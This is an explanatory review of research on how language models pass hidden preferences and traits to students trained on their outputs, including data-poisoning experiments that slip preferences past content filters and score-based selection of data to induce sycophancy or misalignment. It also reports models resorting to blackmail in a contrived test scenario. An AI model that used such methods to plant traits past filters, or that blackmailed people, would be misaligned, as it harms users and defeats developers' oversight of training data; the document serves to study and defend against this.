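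The argument for using a teacher from another family still holds if a little transfer between families remains. An unrelated student can't make much use of accidental links inside the teacher, which no outside filter can recognise. It can learn from meanings that many models share, but an unrelated model should also be able to spot those, so a developer could use one as a filter. Together, a teacher from another family and a careful filter should stop nearly all transfer. They would fail to stop a signal that an unrelated student can learn from but the filter misses.

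### Preferences that cross through ordinary text

In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues seem to have found such a signal. They told a teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to love Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, and to keep its answers short. The teacher then answered the 52,000 everyday instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset.

The researchers filtered the answers in two stages. They first used about 100 search patterns per target to remove references such as "Parliament" for the United Kingdom. They then gave GPT-5.1-mini a full explanation of the method and the target, and had it rate each remaining answer three times. They discarded any answer in which it detected even slight positive sentiment towards the target. The surviving answers look ordinary. For instance, when asked what an API is, the UK-loving Gemma replied, "A software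 intermediary."

Nearly every student still picked up the preferences, including GPT-4.1 and OLMo-2 students trained on Gemma's answers. Control students stayed near zero. The clearest exception was GPT-4.1 as a Stalin-loving teacher, possibly because its safety training kept it from adopting the role.

Draganov and colleagues also trained three newer or unrelated students on 20,000 of Gemma-3-12B's answers. The table shows how often each student named the target as its favourite, which the control students never did.

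| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Belonging to the teacher's model family made no consistent difference to how much a student learned. For Reagan, the student from the teacher's family learned the least and the Qwen student learned the most. None of the three students shares the teacher's base model, but *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a 2025 post by the same team, tested one that did. That student, built on Gemma-3-12B, acquired the preferences about as readily as one built on Qwen3-14B. With number lists, a gap of tens of percentage points between two such students would be normal.

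The kind of request mattered much more. Draganov and colleagues sorted the Alpaca instructions by how many different replies would be reasonable. Gemma students named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 answers that a Catholicism-loving teacher gave to the most open-ended requests. The figure was below 20% for moderately open requests. A teacher has more room to express a preference through its choice of words and images when a request is open-ended than when it is asked for ten numbers, which leaves almost no room. Feng and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues that fits this pattern. In that work, influence carried over to a different model less readily through numbers than through natural language.

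### The log-linear account

A trait can also cross between models when no teacher writes any of the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with an existing preference dataset, in which each example has a request p, a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻. Training on such data makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. They used a model to score every example by how much a system prompt s, such as "You really love owls", strengthens the model's own preference for r⁺:

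score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

They then trained a student on the highest-scoring examples, without the system prompt.

Suppose the request is about storing onions. Without the owl prompt, the model gives the preferred reply a log probability of −20 and the rejected reply −22, a gap of 2. With the owl prompt, the values are −20.5 and −23, a gap of 2.5. The example's score is the increase in the gap, 0.5. Neither reply mentions owls, but the owl prompt lowered the rejected reply's log probability more than the preferred reply's.

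To explain why such examples would teach a student to love owls, Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that a model's log probabilities have a simple structure:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that represents the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is another that represents the request and reply. According to lecture notes by Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lists of about 10,000 numbers capture much of the structure in real models. The effect of the owl prompt is then a direction, v, equal to φ(s) minus the φ for no system prompt. An example's score is approximately

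v · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]

so a high score means that the example points slightly towards loving owls.

These small contributions can add up. Suppose v is (1, 0), and each of 1,000 selected examples is either (0.05, 1) or (0.05, −1) at random. Each example points almost entirely in a direction unrelated to owls, and its cosine similarity to v is only 0.05. But the first entries add up to 50, while the second entries mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 32 or −32. The sum therefore has a cosine similarity to v of about 0.85. A person reading the examples one at a time would have little chance of noticing what they have in common.

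The account predicts that traits will transfer between models if ψ is roughly the same in all of them, because examples that point towards owls in one model will do so in another. The experiments support this. In one, a model with a system prompt telling it to answer in Spanish scored the examples. The dataset contained no Spanish, but students trained on the selected examples began to answer in Spanish. Aden-Ali and colleagues report that such effects persist in models with different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* used the same method on another preference dataset to select examples that would produce sycophancy or misalignment. Compared with a random selection from the same data, these examples strengthened the intended trait in every student model tested.

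However, the assumption about ψ can't hold equally well for all data. Shetty and colleagues use the same formula to explain the owl experiment, since numbers written by an owl-loving teacher will tend to have positive scores. If other models represented those numbers the same way, the lists should also work on those models, but they mostly don't. Models probably agree much more about ordinary sentences than about arbitrary numbers. Shetty and colleagues also mention that the log-linear structure is absent from untrained models and emerges during pretraining.

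These experiments also show that the safeguard would have to cover more than the models that write training data. Developers also use models to choose or rank examples, and a model's preferences could influence a student from another family through those choices.

### One phenomenon or two

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary text and number lists pass on traits in the same way. According to the 2025 post, its method "isn't strictly subliminal", because answers to open-ended requests can keep faint associations with the target. For example, the filters let through a UK-loving teacher's comparison of winter to a grey tweed cloak and a Catholicism-loving teacher's comparison of homework to a thorny crown.

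A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* preferred to use "subliminal learning" only for effects that don't cross between models, and to call the effect reported there "subtle generalization". The distinction is useful, but it makes the base-model condition true by definition, so no experiment could count against it.

Another participant suggested that the same mechanism transfers traits through both ordinary text and numbers. On this view, every training example nudges the student slightly, and a biased teacher makes many of the nudges point loosely towards the target. The direction of each nudge is similar across different models for ordinary text, but not for numbers. A third participant replied that these are two mechanisms, because any model can learn a real-world connection, such as the one between tweed and the UK, but not one that exists only in another model's weights.

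If faint meaning explains the results with ordinary text, a shared base model could still matter for data with no relevant meaning, such as number lists. If ordinary text and number lists transfer traits through the same mechanism, how much the base model matters depends on how many of the relevant links the two models share. Under either explanation, the argument for using a teacher from another family fails for ordinary text unless developers can filter out whatever carries the trait.

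Several findings suggest that the data carries faint meaning related to the target. When students didn't pick up the teacher's exact preference, they tended to pick up a related one. Some students of a Stalin-loving teacher preferred Lenin, and some students of a Catholicism-loving teacher preferred Eastern Orthodoxy. A commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 the first 1,000 examples from each dataset, leaving out the most obvious ones, and asked it to guess the target. It identified the UK and New York City and guessed Russia for Stalin, but missed Catholicism and Reagan. The commenter thought the preferences Claude missed had transferred more strongly, so whether a model can guess the target may be a poor guide to how dangerous the data is.

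In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov and colleagues argue that a few overt examples can't be the whole cause, because the preference survived both a filter given the target and a paraphrase of every answer by another model. They write that they don't know what carries it. Their experiments with steering vectors are also hard to explain by meaning alone. They steered a teacher towards a target and left its answers unfiltered. Many of these answers openly favoured the target, but students usually named it or something similar less than 20% of the time.

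Paraphrasing the teacher's answers can weaken transfer through ordinary text, but not reliably. GPT-4.1 students trained on Gemma's answers named Reagan 80% of the time without paraphrasing and 60% with it. For GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut that figure from 78% to 24%, but the student's preference for the UK rose from 36% to 52%. The transfer that remains is better evidence against exact wording as the carrier than against meaning, because paraphrasing keeps the content of each answer.

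A stricter filter had a larger effect. Feng and colleagues listed words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found that about 1 in 200 of the published answers contained one. They rechecked a sample with Gemini 3.5 Flash, giving it the original judge instructions. Gemini rejected about half of the answers that contained a listed word and 2% of the others. They then regenerated the data and filtered it with Gemini. Students trained with LoRA at rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often as before, and the reduction was larger at rank 256.

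This suggests that meaning that leaked into the data explains a good part of the effect, at least for Catholicism, though each comparison had only one run. Feng and colleagues also report that in follow-up work, people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading the data. The transfer that remained after the stricter filter could come from meaning that Gemini also missed, or from something else.

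Mixing teachers could help show whether real-world associations or model-specific links carry a preference through ordinary text. In Schrodi and colleagues' experiments, mixing teachers usually weakened transfer through number lists. If real-world associations carry the preference, a mixture of answers from UK-loving Gemma and GPT-4.1 teachers should transfer it about as well as the same number of answers from one of them. If model-specific links carry it, the mixture should transfer it less well.

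A more direct test would be to strengthen the filter until neither people nor models from several families could guess the target, then train two students on the remaining data, one built on the teacher's base model and one on a different base model. If only the first student acquired the preference, the remaining signal would be specific to the base model, and using a teacher from another family would have blocked it. If neither did, the preference had probably been passing through the meaning of the text, which the filter removed. If both did, an unrelated student could acquire the preference from data in which neither people nor models could detect it, which would be the worst result for the safeguard.

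### Traits that follow the teacher in practice

Developers often train a model on example answers from another model in the same family, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) studied the effects of this practice, looking at three unwanted traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, expressed negative emotion when users kept telling it that it was wrong, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

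The researchers took 10,000 requests from the training data for Olmo 3, an open model, and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on four sets of answers to them. One set each came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and the fourth was Olmo's original training answers, which other open models had written. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the other three sets. Negative emotion depended much more on the requests than on which model had answered them.

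Changing the teacher's family removed two of the three traits. The simplest explanation is that the other teachers showed less of these traits, since students' scores broadly followed their teachers' scores. The result therefore doesn't show that a different base model blocked the traits. A student trained by Kimi might acquire Kimi's undesirable traits instead.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also have different initializations, although they belong to the same family. The traits still passed between them, which the researchers count as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause. Their conclusion is reasonable, because the known transfer between different base models through number lists is probably too weak to explain effects like these. The transfer between the Gemini models also means a developer can't rely on a different base model alone to keep out a teacher's traits.

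The traits were hard to filter out. Dropping the 734 requests whose answers mentioned a date hardly changed date confusion, but keeping those requests and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's eliminated it. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail when they dropped 540 role-play requests or replaced the answers to them. Deleting the most relevant examples seems to leave the student to learn its behaviour from milder signs elsewhere in the data, while replacing their answers teaches it a different behaviour.

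Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, ran a similar experiment with openly available models, but with teacher and student from different families. The teachers answered about 20,000 ordinary requests.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Gemma 3 | Qwen3.5 base | Rose, even after filtering |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 Super | Rose from about 5% to 26% |
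| Blackmail | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 base | At most 1% |
| Denying facts that the Chinese government censors | Qwen3.5 | Llama 3.2 | About 35% after filtering, against 1% before training |

In the last experiment, a filter flagged only four of the 20,000 examples as related to China, so almost none of the transfer came from openly relevant answers. Later work by others suggests that more general political content might be responsible. In the first experiment, Conmy also checked whether Qwen had become gloomy because it had learned to identify as Gemma, which has a reputation for gloominess. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google changed what the student called itself but did not improve its mood scores.

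Replacement again worked better than deletion. Dropping the role-play requests left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26%, while keeping the requests but using Qwen's answers reduced it to 8.7%. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma lowered Llama's rate of denying facts to about 5%. A teacher from another family can therefore help, but in these experiments it helped by supplying better answers on the relevant subjects, which requires the developer to know what the problem is.

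Conmy considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation because the models have different bases, but leaves open whether the cause is the effect Draganov and colleagues found or generalization from some less obvious trait. The failure with Qwen shows that ordinary text doesn't always transfer traits across families. But the negative emotion did transfer from a Gemma teacher to Qwen, so one trait's failure to transfer is weak evidence that another will fail too.

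### Checking for shared weights

Accepting any teacher with a different base model is a simple safety test that assumes traits travel only through features of the network that depend on its starting weights. Madl examined more sophisticated tests with the same assumption, including coverage, which predicted transfer well in the digit classifier. In a language model, however, such a test can miss a preference that passes through similarities between words.

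Madl calls this false assurance, and the same problem affects the rule about base models. Knowing where both sets of weights came from helps assess the risk from accidental links, but not the risk from a preference carried by tweed cloaks and thorny crowns. Madl found no test that reliably detects any of the naturally occurring routes in language models before training. Scanning the trained student for words that have become unusually likely can reveal some preferences, but it can miss broader behaviour such as sycophancy.

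Some evidence, however, supports the argument that an unrelated model could serve as a filter. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, SALVE, a method that searches for a system prompt to explain a dataset, recovered signs of sycophancy and misalignment from the selected preference examples. On random selections from the same dataset, it almost always produced generic prompts. At least some signals that cross between models can therefore be detected in the data as a whole, even when a judge that reads one example at a time would miss them.

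For data like number lists, choosing a teacher from another model family is likely to prevent most of the transfer. For ordinary text, the evidence gives little reason to expect that changing families will itself protect the student, and the new teacher may pass on unwanted traits of its own. A developer could test for this by training small students on answers from the old and new teachers, along with a control, and comparing how they behave, though this would reveal only the traits the developer thought to measure.
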